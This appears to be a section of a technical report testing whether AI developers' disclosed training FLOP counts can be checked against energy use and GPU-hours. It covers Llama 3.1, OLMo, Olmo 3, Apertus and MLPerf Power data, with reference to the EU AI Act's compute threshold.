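Llama 3.1 405B is the most important case because it is the only run in these tests whose developer disclosed a FLOP count above the EU's 10^25 threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, puts its pretraining at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. The simple formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 for the model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta therefore almost certainly used that formula, which leaves out the extra arithmetic for attention.

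Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s and reports the speed of three configurations.

| GPUs | Sequence length (tokens) | Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The GPU-hours can be estimated from these speeds. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time was effective training. If the chips averaged 400 TFLOP/s during 90% of the run, the total is

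3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (400 × 10^12 × 0.9) = 1.06 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 29 million GPU-hours

On 16,384 GPUs, that is about 75 days.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip energy | 29.3 million hours × 700 W | 20,500 MWh |
| Ceiling | 29.3 million hours × 989 TFLOP/s | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 2.1 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOPs |
| Position of Meta's count | 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.04 × 10^26 | 36% |
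| Position with attention included | 4.06 × 10^25 ÷ 1.04 × 10^26 | 39% |

The speeds may already include attention. If so, the GPU-hour calculation should use the larger FLOP count. The total would then be about 31 million GPU-hours, and the two positions would fall to 34% and 36%.

None of this is an independent test, because the GPU-hours were calculated from the FLOP count. The 36% is Meta's 41% utilisation reduced by 10% to account for lost time.

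Meta's reliability data allow a partial check that doesn't depend on the FLOP count. The paper lists every interruption during 54 days of pretraining. If 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout, they accumulated 21 million GPU-hours, which puts the ceiling for those days alone at 7.6 × 10^25 FLOPs. The whole run must have used at least that many GPU-hours, so the position of Meta's count is at most 50%. This rules out a count that is too high for the hardware, but not one that is too low, because the 54 days are only a minimum for the run's length.

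Even so, the estimate puts the model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The bottom of the working range is about twice that, and the run would have stayed under the threshold only if its utilisation had averaged less than 10%.

### Where the extra attention FLOPs come from

Attention accounts for the gap between Meta's figure and Erben and colleagues' 4.06 × 10^25. The number of FLOPs it uses can be calculated from the model's dimensions.

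In each layer, comparing a token with one earlier token takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the token's internal representation. Combining the results takes the same again. That is 4 FLOPs per number on the forward pass and 12 with the backward pass included. A token has on average half the sequence before it, so

Attention FLOPs per token ≈ 6 × layers × width × sequence length

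where width is the size of the representation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a sequence length of 8,192, attention adds about 1.0 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, or 4% of the 2.4 × 10^12 that the simple formula gives. At 131,072 tokens, it adds 67%.

Meta used long sequences only for about the last 800 billion tokens, and lengthened them in six stages. Treating all of those tokens as coming in full-length sequences, and the other 14.8 trillion as coming in sequences of 8,192, gives a total of 4.07 × 10^25 FLOPs. This slightly overcounts the FLOPs from the long sequences, but the total is very close to Erben and colleagues' figure. About half of the added FLOPs come from the 5% of tokens in the long-context stage, so the simple formula would be much less accurate for a developer that used long sequences throughout.

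The choice between the two counts barely affects the test, since it moves the position by less than three percentage points. The uncertainty about GPU-hours is about as large.

### Why the 405B run lost so little time

Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions in the 54 days, or between eight and nine a day. Of these, 47 were planned, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the rest. Only three needed significant manual work, compared with OPT's 35 manual restarts. Training was also steadier than OPT's, with few jumps in the error, none of which needed manual correction.

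The 405B run also avoided recomputation, because Meta reduced memory use enough to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without it. This removes one source of disagreement between the official FLOP count and the operations the chips performed, and helps explain why the model's position is higher than BLOOM's 32%.

A metered total would probably be lower than the 20,500 MWh of rated energy, which would raise the model's position in its range. Meta saw the data centre's power change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs stopped to wait for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or for one another. The 16,384 GPUs are rated at 11.5 MW in total, or about 21 MW with the rest of their servers if those resemble NVIDIA's DGX H100. Such large swings suggest that waiting chips drew far less power than busy ones. They also suggest that an inspector with a detailed record of a site's power could see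 when training stopped, and estimate goodput without relying on the developer.

### Llama 3.1 8B falls short

The smallest Llama 3.1 model falls outside its range, although the largest falls inside. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a different open model, lists GPU energy of 1,022 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B and 74 MWh for Llama 2 7B. At 700 W, the first figure corresponds to 1.46 million GPU-hours.

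Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs for the 8B model, which is 14% of the ceiling of 5.2 × 10^24. Llama 3 8B took 8.6 times as many FLOPs as Llama 2 7B but 14 times as much rated energy, even though it was trained on H100s, whose rated efficiency is 1.8 times that of the A100s used for Llama 2.

The model would have needed almost 22 trillion tokens to reach the bottom of its range. The shortfall seems more likely to come from GPU-hours that include work besides the final run, such as restarts or earlier versions of the model, than from slow training. An 8-billion-parameter model is much easier to run efficiently than one with 405 billion, and Meta kept the larger one at around 40% utilization. A breakdown of the hours by job would show which explanation is right, as it would for Lucie 7B.

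## Does the result change when power was recorded during training?

Recording power changes the positions by only about a tenth. The best evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models along with their training data and logs. It recorded GPU power while training several generations of its OLMo language models. Five of these runs, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, have positions between 25% and 34%, inside the working range. The institute's smallest models mostly fall below that range.

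| Run | Chip | Chip energy (MWh) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOPs | Working range (FLOPs) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B, A100 run | A100 | 104 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 29% |
| OLMo 2 7B | H100 | 131 | 4.0 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 4.0 × 10^23 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 13B | H100 | 257 | 5.6 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.8 × 10^23 | 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | H100 | 146 | 6.0 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 | 34% |
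| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | H100 | 681 | 6.0 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |

These are better tests than Meta's because the energy comes from power readings and the FLOP counts come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over into the other. If the institute had understated a model's training tokens by half, the model's position would have halved, which would have been enough to move any of the five runs out of the range.

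### OLMo 7B, trained twice

The institute trained OLMo 7B on both Nvidia and AMD chips to check that its code worked equally well on each. The Nvidia run used 27 servers with eight A100s each. The AMD run used up to 256 servers with four MI250X GPUs each, on the LUMI supercomputer.

Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, measured one server's power every 25 milliseconds, averaged the readings over the whole run and multiplied by the number of servers. They got 104 MWh for the A100 run and 135 MWh for the MI250X run, or 239 MWh in total.

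They also assumed a PUE of 1.1. The published emissions show that the 239 MWh excludes it, although their description reads as if it were included. The 69.78 tonnes for the A100 run equals 104 MWh × 1.1 × 0.61 kg of CO2 per kWh, so the 104 MWh excludes cooling and needs no correction.

The A100 run's position of 29% assumes 2 trillion tokens, the figure in the released model's name. If the run continued to 2.46 trillion, as the main OLMo 7B did, the position would be 35%. A larger uncertainty is whether the power readings covered whole servers or only GPUs, because the paper's text describes server power but its table labels the result GPU power. If they covered whole servers, only about half the energy reached the chips and the position would be 58%, just inside the range.

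Training the MI250X model on 2.46 trillion tokens took 1.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 0.21 TFLOP per joule of recorded energy. This count falls inside the working range if the chip's rated efficiency is between 0.35 and 1.06 TFLOP per joule. If the rating were 0.78, the same as the A100's, the run would have achieved 27% of it. The A100 run delivered 0.22 TFLOP per joule, so the two clusters were almost equally efficient.

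Someone who took the 239 MWh for a single run's energy would get a position of about 15% and reject an honest disclosure.

Energy can also differ considerably between runs of the same size. OLMo's A100 run recorded 41% more energy than the 74 MWh of chip energy reported for Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, also on A100s. The Llama figure is based on the chips' rated power, so its true energy was probably lower and the gap larger.

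At their rated 400 W each, 216 A100s would take 50 days to use 104 MWh. The longer the run lasted beyond that, the further their average draw was below 400 W.

### What the power logs show for OLMo 2

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, describe the same method for OLMo 2. They logged power on one server several times a second and scaled the result up to all the servers. They measured only the GPUs, so they call their estimates a lower bound on total energy. GPU-only measurements help this test because they remove the need to guess the GPUs' share of the servers' energy.

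Scaling up from one server adds some error if that server was unusually busy or idle, although servers working on the same training job mostly speed up and slow down together. Laboratory metering would be more precise.

While OLMo 2 7B was training, its GPUs averaged more than 600 W, over 85% of the H100's rated 700 W. Their power draw fell to just over 100 W during checkpoint saves. These pauses add to GPU-hours at the full rate but to recorded energy at only about a sixth of the normal rate. Frequent pauses therefore lower a run's position less when the test uses recorded energy.

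The published energy figures for OLMo 2 13B differ. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives 257 MWh of GPU energy and a PUE of 1.12, which makes 288 MWh for the site. Morrison and colleagues' table gives 230 MWh. Its other energy figures for OLMo 2 include the PUE, but 230 MWh is about the result of dividing 257 by 1.12 instead of multiplying. Both papers report emissions of 101 tonnes, which fits 288 MWh. Using 230 MWh as the chip energy would raise the 13B model's position from 33% to 37%.

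### The smallest models fall below the range

The 2025 paper also lists models as small as 20 million parameters, which the institute trained for internal experiments. Their energy figures include a PUE of 1.2, so the table below shows them divided by 1.2.

| Active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Chip energy (MWh) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 60 million | 1.7 | 1.0 | 12% |
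| 150 million | 1.7 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 300 million | 1.7 | 4.2 | 14% |
| 700 million | 1.7 | 6.7 | 21% |
| 1 billion | 3.0 | 25 | 14% |
| 1 billion (mixture of experts) | 5.0 | 45 | 13% |

Only the 700-million-parameter model falls inside the range. The parameter counts are rounded, so a billion-parameter model could be 10% or 20% larger, but that wouldn't bring either of the other two into the range.

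Small models probably do worse because a chip finishes their arithmetic quickly and spends more of its time on other work, such as loading text and exchanging results with other chips. Engineers in Switzerland saw a related effect when they moved from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion one. The smaller model went through training data so much faster that storage problems they thought they had solved came back.

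The mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, used about as much energy per trillion tokens as the ordinary billion-parameter model. Morrison and colleagues think it was slightly less efficient because routing tokens to experts takes extra work.

A regulator would rarely have to test models this small. The 20-million-parameter run used about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, 1/50,000 of the EU's threshold. But these results mean that 20% isn't a safe lower limit for honest developers, even when the energy figure is good. They also make it less likely that size alone explains the results for Lucie 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, because OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B are about as large and fall inside their ranges.

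### Olmo 3 has both power and GPU-hours

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours and energy for every stage of training Olmo 3, so we can directly compare a test that uses recorded energy with one that uses GPU-hours.

The reported figures are for site energy, which is the recorded GPU energy multiplied by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. Dividing by the product, 2.088, gives the recorded GPU energy. For the 32B model's pretraining, this reduces 1,422,705 kWh to 681,000 kWh, an average of 649 W per GPU over 1.05 million GPU-hours.

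| Stage | Average draw (W) | Utilisation, from GPU-hours | Position, from recorded energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, pretraining | 621 | 30% | 34% |
| 32B, pretraining | 649 | 31% | 33% |
| 7B, mid-training | 498 | 24% | 34% |
| 32B, mid-training (first run) | 668 | 37% | 39% |
| 7B, long context | 348 | 12% | 25% |
| 32B, long context | 541 | 11% | 15% |

In pretraining, the chips drew 89% and 93% of their rated 700 W. A developer that assumed rated power would have overstated the chips' energy by 8% to 13%, and its positions would have been lower by the same proportion. This error is small compared with the working range, which spans a factor of three. It suggests that Meta's figures for the Llama models, which are based on rated power, are roughly right if its GPU-hours are right.

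Mid-training is a shorter stage in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected data. Across the four pretraining and mid-training rows, utilisation varies from 24% to 37%, but the position varies only from 33% to 39%. The 7B model's chips did less arithmetic and drew less power in mid-training than in pretraining, so these effects cancelled out. Google's four TPU v3 models showed the same pattern. If it holds more widely, recorded energy is a better guide to FLOPs than GPU-hours, though two models on one cluster are little evidence.

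The long-context rows are less reliable. The simple formula leaves out attention, so the true positions must be higher.

### Reinforcement learning uses power without many FLOPs

After pretraining, the institute used reinforcement learning to make a reasoning version of each model, called Think. The model writes long answers to problems, a program checks them, and training adjusts the model towards the correct ones. One group of GPUs generates the answers and another updates the model.

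For the 32B Think model, the generating GPUs used 68,500 GPU-hours and about 41,000 kWh, an average of roughly 600 W per GPU. The working range for that energy is 4.2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs. The GPUs that updated the model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the generating GPUs produced about as many, at two FLOPs per parameter per token, they performed around 1.2 × 10^21 useful FLOPs, which gives a position of 0.6%. Ten times as many tokens would raise the position to only 6%.

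This resembles the one-sample case that Enskat and Wiesner measured, in which a GPU mostly waited for memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each token. Morrison and colleagues say that the generators do the same work as a model serving users. But the generators' chips drew far closer to full power than Enskat and Wiesner's did, so you couldn't tell from power draw alone how little arithmetic they were doing.

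The GPUs that updated the model, by contrast, were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for answers, and averaged around 210 W. Their position was about 12%.

Reinforcement learning and the related fine-tuning specific to the Think version used only about 6% of the energy of the 32B model's final training, so the overall position hardly changes. If a developer used half its energy on reinforcement learning, its position would be much lower, and an outsider who applied the 20% to 60% range to its total energy would overestimate its FLOPs.

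### Experiments can use more energy than the final runs

Energy for a whole project includes tests, failed runs and comparisons between settings, which the Commission lets providers leave out of their FLOP counts. Morrison and colleagues measured this development work for the OLMo models up to OLMo 2. Its 813 runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh. The final runs used 913 MWh, so development took about a third of the total energy. Correcting the 13B model's figure to 288 MWh barely changes this share. Development took 41% of the total GPU-hours.

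Development's share was much higher for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues (2026) attribute 82.2% of its 8.34 million GPU-hours and 80.9% of its GPU energy to development. They compare this with about 50% in the earlier work, but the abstract of the earlier paper gives that figure as a percentage of the final training, not of the total, so the increase is larger than their comparison suggests.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Share of GPU-hours spent on development |
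| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% to 93% |

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each has its own settings to test. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate, based on financial disclosures from three large AI companies, that final training runs account for only 10% to 23% of the companies' spending on research and development compute.

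Testing a whole project's energy instead of a single run's gives a very different result. The GPU energy for all of Olmo 3's training and development was about 4,900 MWh, which implies a working range of 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. The two pretraining runs together took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, a position of 6%. The top of the range is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, though each model took less than an eighth of that.

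The project total still excludes the energy used to generate synthetic training data, which the institute produced on another supercomputer with MI250X chips. If each logical GPU drew 200 W, as Morrison and colleagues assume, generating the data took about 970 MWh, slightly more than all of Olmo 3's final training runs.

### Apertus 70B has an assumed power figure

Apertus 70B is an open model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 6 million GPU-hours and about 5 GWh. The run is the largest of the openly documented ones in this group, at about two thirds of the EU compute threshold.

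The 5 GWh figure depends on the developers' estimate that each chip drew 560 W on average. They multiplied that by 4,096 chips and 90 days to get 4.95 GWh. The chips are NVIDIA GH200 modules, which each combine a GPU of the H100's generation with a CPU, and the centre capped each module at 660 W.

The calculation also doesn't match the GPU-hours. Running 4,096 chips for 90 days takes 8.8 million GPU-hours, not 6 million. At 560 W, 6 million GPU-hours would use only about 3.4 GWh. The developers probably didn't use all 4,096 chips for the whole period, since a published chart of the training speed covers runs on 2,048.

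If the GPU in each module has the H100's peak rate and rated efficiency, the count falls inside the range in all four tests.

| Basis | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 GWh, as published | 2.5 × 10^25 | 27% |
| 3.4 GWh, from 6 million GPU-hours | 1.7 × 10^25 | 39% |
| 6 million GPU-hours | 2.1 × 10^25 | 32% |
| 8.8 million GPU-hours | 3.2 × 10^25 | 21% |

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that, after months of tuning, the system processed about 723 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 6 million GPU-hours would cover 15.6 trillion tokens, which take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOPs by the simple formula, within 3% of the published count. The match is so close that the 6 million GPU-hours may have been calculated from the speed and the token count, as LLaMA-65B's seem to have been.

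Coles and colleagues also describe a way to get more arithmetic from the same electricity. By default, the modules reserve a large part of their power for memory. An NVIDIA feature called vBoost slows the memory and speeds up the GPU's processing cores without raising total power, and the engineers measured more tokens per second with it. An outsider who knew only the power cap and the energy used would not see this gain.

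The more awkward problem for a regulator is that the range estimated from 5 GWh, 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, includes the EU threshold. A regulator could not tell from energy alone whether Apertus was above or below the threshold, even though the published count is clearly below it.

### Other disclosures that don't qualify

Several other recent reports give some of the right figures, but none allows an independent test.

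- *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the model's successor, multiplies measured GPU-hours by the same assumed 560 W. The logged training segments come to about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh, out of 9 million GPU-hours that the project received in total. Because the power is assumed, the energy adds nothing to the GPU-hours.
- *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates its FLOPs from GPU-hours, the A100's peak rate and an observed utilisation of about 21%. Multiplying the same 235,000 pretraining GPU-hours by 400 W would give 94 MWh, and the position would come out at 21% however many tokens the model had processed.
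- *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) tracks energy use, but only for fine-tuning, so the figure says nothing about the much larger computation that produced the underlying models.
- Lucie 7B has a FLOP count that doesn't depend on its energy, but Léobet and colleagues averaged the power over every job on the partition.

Large surveys don't fill the gap either. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* drew on Epoch AI's database of 897 notable models and found that only 131, or 15%, listed both training time and number of chips. For another 103, it worked backwards from the FLOP count, assuming that chips achieve about 27% of their peak rate. It then estimated energy for both groups from rated power. Its estimate of 32.8 GWh for GPT-4 is based on 57 million A100 GPU-hours, so it can't be used to check that model's compute.

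## What do MLPerf Power and laboratory measurements add?

MLPerf Power and laboratory measurements supply energy readings for known workloads, which show how large the error in a FLOP estimate is when the energy figure is accurate. MLPerf Power is the procedure for recording how much energy the industry's MLPerf tests use. In the smaller laboratory studies, researchers ran chosen workloads on a few machines and compared power with the amount of arithmetic done, or compared one way of measuring power with another.

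In these measurements, power changes much less than arithmetic does. In the largest laboratory study, an error of about 10% in power becomes one of 20% to 35% in FLOPs. Calibrating the estimate on the same machine with similar workloads can reduce its error to about 10%, but the evidence for that comes from two very small machines.

### What MLPerf Power measures

In an MLPerf training test, a company trains a standard model on standard data until the model reaches a target quality, and reports how long that took. Companies can also choose to measure and report the energy used, following the rules in *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024).

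Submitters measure each server's power with sensors already in their clusters. If they can't read servers individually, they may read the unit that distributes power to a group of servers, as long as every server in the group is working on the job. They may estimate the power of network switches if they document how, because some switches don't report their power and cloud companies don't want competitors to learn the layout of their networks.

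Software then calculates each server's energy use from the readings taken between the start and end of training, and adds up the energy used by the servers and switches. This total excludes energy used to prepare the data beforehand, by separate storage systems, and by the building's cooling.

MLPerf requires an external power analyser for most inference tests, which run a finished model. Tschand and colleagues consider this impractical for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. The training figures are therefore measured with the submitter's own instruments and sometimes depend on estimates.

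A submission includes the total energy, the training time, a description of the system, the processed power logs and the sensors' stated accuracy. Submitters must also describe their cooling and any power-saving settings. A committee reviews the package, and accepted results become public.

MLPerf Power's figures leave out PUE because it describes the building rather than the machine and reviewers couldn't verify it. This removes one source of error when estimating FLOPs. But the cooling rule favours liquid-cooled servers, because the figures include the power used by fans inside an air-cooled server but not by the pumps outside a liquid-cooled one.

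Tschand and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the procedure to meet the AI Act's requirement to document energy use. That would help an energy-based check, since the Act currently accepts estimates instead of measurements.

### Counting the FLOPs in a benchmark run

MLPerf reports the energy for a fixed task but no FLOP total, so an outsider has to count the FLOPs. For a test that pretrains a model, the usual formula applies, and the token count is the number of samples processed times the number of tokens per sample.

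In the 2025 round, MLPerf Training v5.0, only Lenovo submitted power measurements. Genkina reports in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that Lenovo's system used 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kWh, to fine-tune a language model on two of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. That figure can't be right. In the 2024 round, a server with eight H100s finished MLPerf's language-model fine-tuning test in half an hour and used about 12 megajoules. Even if Lenovo's machine drew 10.2 kW, the full rating of an H100 server, it would need about a week to use 6.11 gigajoules. The true figure was probably 6.11 megajoules, or 1.7 kWh.

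The 2024 H100 result is a safer example. Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* describes a submission by a data-centre company that entered as Sustainable Metal Cloud. The task is to fine-tune Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters to the model and trains only those.

LoRA changes the FLOP count. The chips skip the half of the backward pass that works out how each of the 70 billion frozen parameters should change. Each token therefore takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter instead of 6, or 2.8 × 10^11 in total. (This ignores attention and the small added parameters.)

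The single server used 11.8 megajoules over 29.1 minutes, an average of 6.74 kW. Its eight GPUs have a combined rating of 5.6 kW, about 55% of a DGX H100's rated power, so they can't have drawn more than 83% of the server's average power.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server energy | Metered | 11.8 MJ |
| Chip energy | 55% to 83% of server energy | 6.5 to 9.8 MJ |
| Ceiling | Chip energy × 1.41 × 10^12 | 9.1 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
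| Working range | 20% of the lower ceiling to 60% of the higher | 1.8 × 10^18 to 8.3 × 10^18 FLOPs |
| Tokens that would fit | Working range ÷ 2.8 × 10^11 | 6.5 million to 30 million |

Firmus doesn't list the number of samples, so calculating the result's position requires the run's log. If the log showed 2,000 samples of 8,192 tokens each (both numbers are invented), the run would total 16.4 million tokens and 4.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Its position would be 33% to 50%, depending on the GPUs' share of the power.

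Firmus also ran MLPerf's GPT-3 test, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, on 512 H100s and used 468 kWh. Each token takes 6 × 175 billion FLOPs. If all 468 kWh had reached the chips and gone into 16-bit arithmetic at the rated efficiency, it would have been enough for 2.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 2.3 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the test covers less than 1% of its full training run.

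### The same task on more chips

Firmus ran the fine-tuning task on one, eight and 64 servers. The energy figures below are for the direct current that the power supplies produce from mains electricity.

| GPUs | Time (minutes) | GPU-hours | Power per server (kW) | Network's share of energy | Total energy (MJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 29.1 | 3.9 | 6.74 | none | 11.8 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.85 | 26% | 20.4 |
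| 512 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 4.75 | 16% | 45.8 |

Training on 64 times as many chips took 93% less time but used almost four times as much energy. Tschand and colleagues attribute the extra energy to the switches and to chips spending more of their time communicating and less computing.

If all three runs processed the same number of tokens, a GPU-hour on the largest cluster did only about a fifth as much useful arithmetic as one on a single server. Power per server was only 30% lower, so FLOPs per joule would be about three quarters lower. The true difference is probably smaller, because training on more chips often takes more tokens to reach the same quality. Even so, two reviewed results for the same task on the same chip give very different FLOPs per joule.

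The network's share is also an estimate. Firmus assumed each switch drew 1,610 W and attributed that power to the job in proportion to the ports it used. The figure for the servers' energy is better supported, since Firmus read the power supplies' sensors once a second.

### Few submissions include power

MLPerf first accepted power readings for training in its 2024 round. MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, counted more than 205 results from 17 organisations in that round. Tschand and colleagues had 12 training results with power, about 6% of that total. The other 1,829 measurements in their dataset are for inference, on machines from tiny sensors to data-centre servers. MLCommons (2025) counted 201 results from 20 organisations in the 2025 round, and only Lenovo submitted power data.

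The MLPerf results that include power measurements also come from small systems. Tschand and colleagues put the largest at about 500 kW, and they estimate that some clusters in the speed-only results drew around 10 MW. The GPUs alone in the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B had a combined power rating of 11.5 MW. MLPerf Power therefore has no measurements at the scale of the training runs that regulators care about most.

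This makes it hard to compare generations of chips. Because the fine-tuning task is fixed, the ratio of two runs' energy use gives their relative FLOPs per joule without a FLOP count, if they processed a similar number of tokens. If Lenovo's figure was really 6.11 megajoules, its two Blackwell GPUs used half as much energy as Firmus' eight H100s, and so delivered about twice as many FLOPs per joule. Some of that gain may come from using two chips instead of eight.

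A doubling in efficiency would fit the production runs. OLMo 7B trained on A100s at 0.22 TFLOP per joule of recorded energy, and Olmo 3 32B trained on H100s at 0.47. GPT-3 trained on V100s at 0.07, but its energy figure covers more than the chips. Tschand and colleagues report a fourfold gain across successive versions of one unnamed AI chip, but warn that MLPerf hasn't verified those numbers.

An old chip's FLOPs per joule is therefore a poor guide to a new one's, and MLPerf Power could supply up-to-date figures if more companies submitted results.

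### Why benchmark runs differ from production runs

Companies enter MLPerf to show how fast their machines are. In the 2026 round, NVIDIA reported finishing the Llama 3.1 405B test in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. That is about 970 GPU-hours, compared with the roughly 29 million that Meta probably needed to train the real model on H100s. In seven minutes, a cluster is unlikely to lose a server, hit a storage fault or restart from an old checkpoint. Production runs have all of these problems, and in OPT's run, less than half of the time produced training that was kept.

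Engineers also tune each entry for the task. Tschand and colleagues compared inference results from identical data-centre hardware in successive rounds, so any gains probably came from software. Efficiency improved in 89% of the comparisons, and by more than half in 18%. On one small system that ran an image classifier, software changes over four rounds raised efficiency by 28% with little loss of speed. Submitters can optimise for speed or for energy, and the results can differ greatly. An outsider would need to know which they chose before using a figure to judge a production run.

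Submitters also tune number formats, using lower precision where they can still meet MLPerf's quality target. In one inference test with a strict accuracy target, companies moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic once their chips supported it. The test's efficiency then rose from about half to about 85% of that of a version with a looser target. An outsider would therefore need to know an entry's number format too.

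These differences push the result in both directions. Short, well-tuned runs on one server make a chip look more efficient than it would be over months of training. Spreading a small fine-tuning job over 512 GPUs to finish it in two minutes makes the chip look less efficient, and a developer would do that only to win on speed. MLPerf results are more useful for checking how to convert server energy into chip energy than for predicting a production run's FLOPs per joule.

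### How far servers fall below their rated power

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between rated and actual power for a whole server in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. They used Brookhaven National Laboratory's measurements of an eight-GPU H100 server training several models. Because measurements of one server can't show the effects of communication between servers, they added Firmus' MLPerf results.

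Even under heavy workloads, the servers averaged no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kW, or about 7.75 kW. Firmus' servers drew 66% of the rating when run alone and 47% in the 64-server run. Firmus cools its servers by immersing them in liquid, so they have no fans, which probably explains part of the difference.

If a regulator followed Erben and colleagues' proposal using only a data sheet, this gap would make its FLOP estimate at least 24% too low.

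The measurement also suggests a better value than 55% for the chips' share of server energy. During Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, the GPUs averaged 649 W each, or 5.2 kW for eight, which is 67% of 7.75 kW. The 67% is approximate because the two power figures come from different machines, but it agrees with the evidence from BLOOM that data-sheet ratings understate the chips' share. Using 67% for Lucie 7B would lower its position from 8% to under 7%, making its low FLOP count a little harder to explain.

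Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts a server's power from its FLOP rate. The model's average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates that start from rated power. This improves predictions of energy from FLOPs, but a regulator needs to estimate FLOPs from power, and the error in that direction is larger.

Part of the reason is that a server has a maximum power draw. Newkirk and colleagues model a server's power as the sum of its components' power, each of which rises with computation until it reaches a limit. Once the total levels off, a wide range of FLOP rates would produce almost the same power reading.

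### From power back to FLOPs

Enskat and Wiesner provide the data for calculating that error on single chips. They ran nearly 3,000 short training jobs on five NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU. The jobs covered three families of language models, three number formats, two text lengths and seven batch sizes (the number of text samples the chip processes together). They repeated each combination four times.

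On every chip, power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation. Predicting power from that line gave average errors of 3.5% to 13.7%, with 11.0% for the A100. The relationship is

Power = base + slope × utilisation

so an outsider who has measured the power can calculate

Utilisation = (power − base) ÷ slope

The error in estimated utilisation is the error in power divided by the slope. In Enskat and Wiesner's averages for the A100, power rose from 189 W at 0.4% utilisation to 307 W at 28.1%, or 4.3 W per percentage point. (Their own fitted slope is 4.49.) An 11% error on 307 W is 34 W, which corresponds to 7.9 points of utilisation. The outsider would estimate a utilisation between about 20% and 36% when the true figure is 28%.

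That is an error of 28% in the FLOP count, about two and a half times the error in power. The FLOP error is larger because only 118 W of the 307 W depends on how much arithmetic the chip does. The outsider's error is a percentage of the whole 307 W, but the calculation assigns all of it to those 118 W. The same calculation for the other chips gives similar results.

| GPU | Power at batch size 128 (W) | Watts per point of utilisation | Average power error | Resulting FLOP error |
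| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 307 | 4.3 | 11.0% | 28% |
| L40 | 315 | 3.7 | 7.8% | 21% |
| L4 | 70 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 34% |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 201 | 2.6 | 12.5% | 27% |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 169 | 4.9 | 12.5% | 29% |
| AMD MI210 | 148 | 1.8 | 13.7% | 26% |

These are approximate, because the average power errors cover all batch sizes and the table applies them to the largest one.

The L4, a small chip for running trained models, has the smallest power error and the largest FLOP error. It drew 63 W at 0.5% utilisation and 70 W at 22.3%. Its power draw hardly changes, so it is easy to predict but a poor basis for estimating how much arithmetic the chip did.

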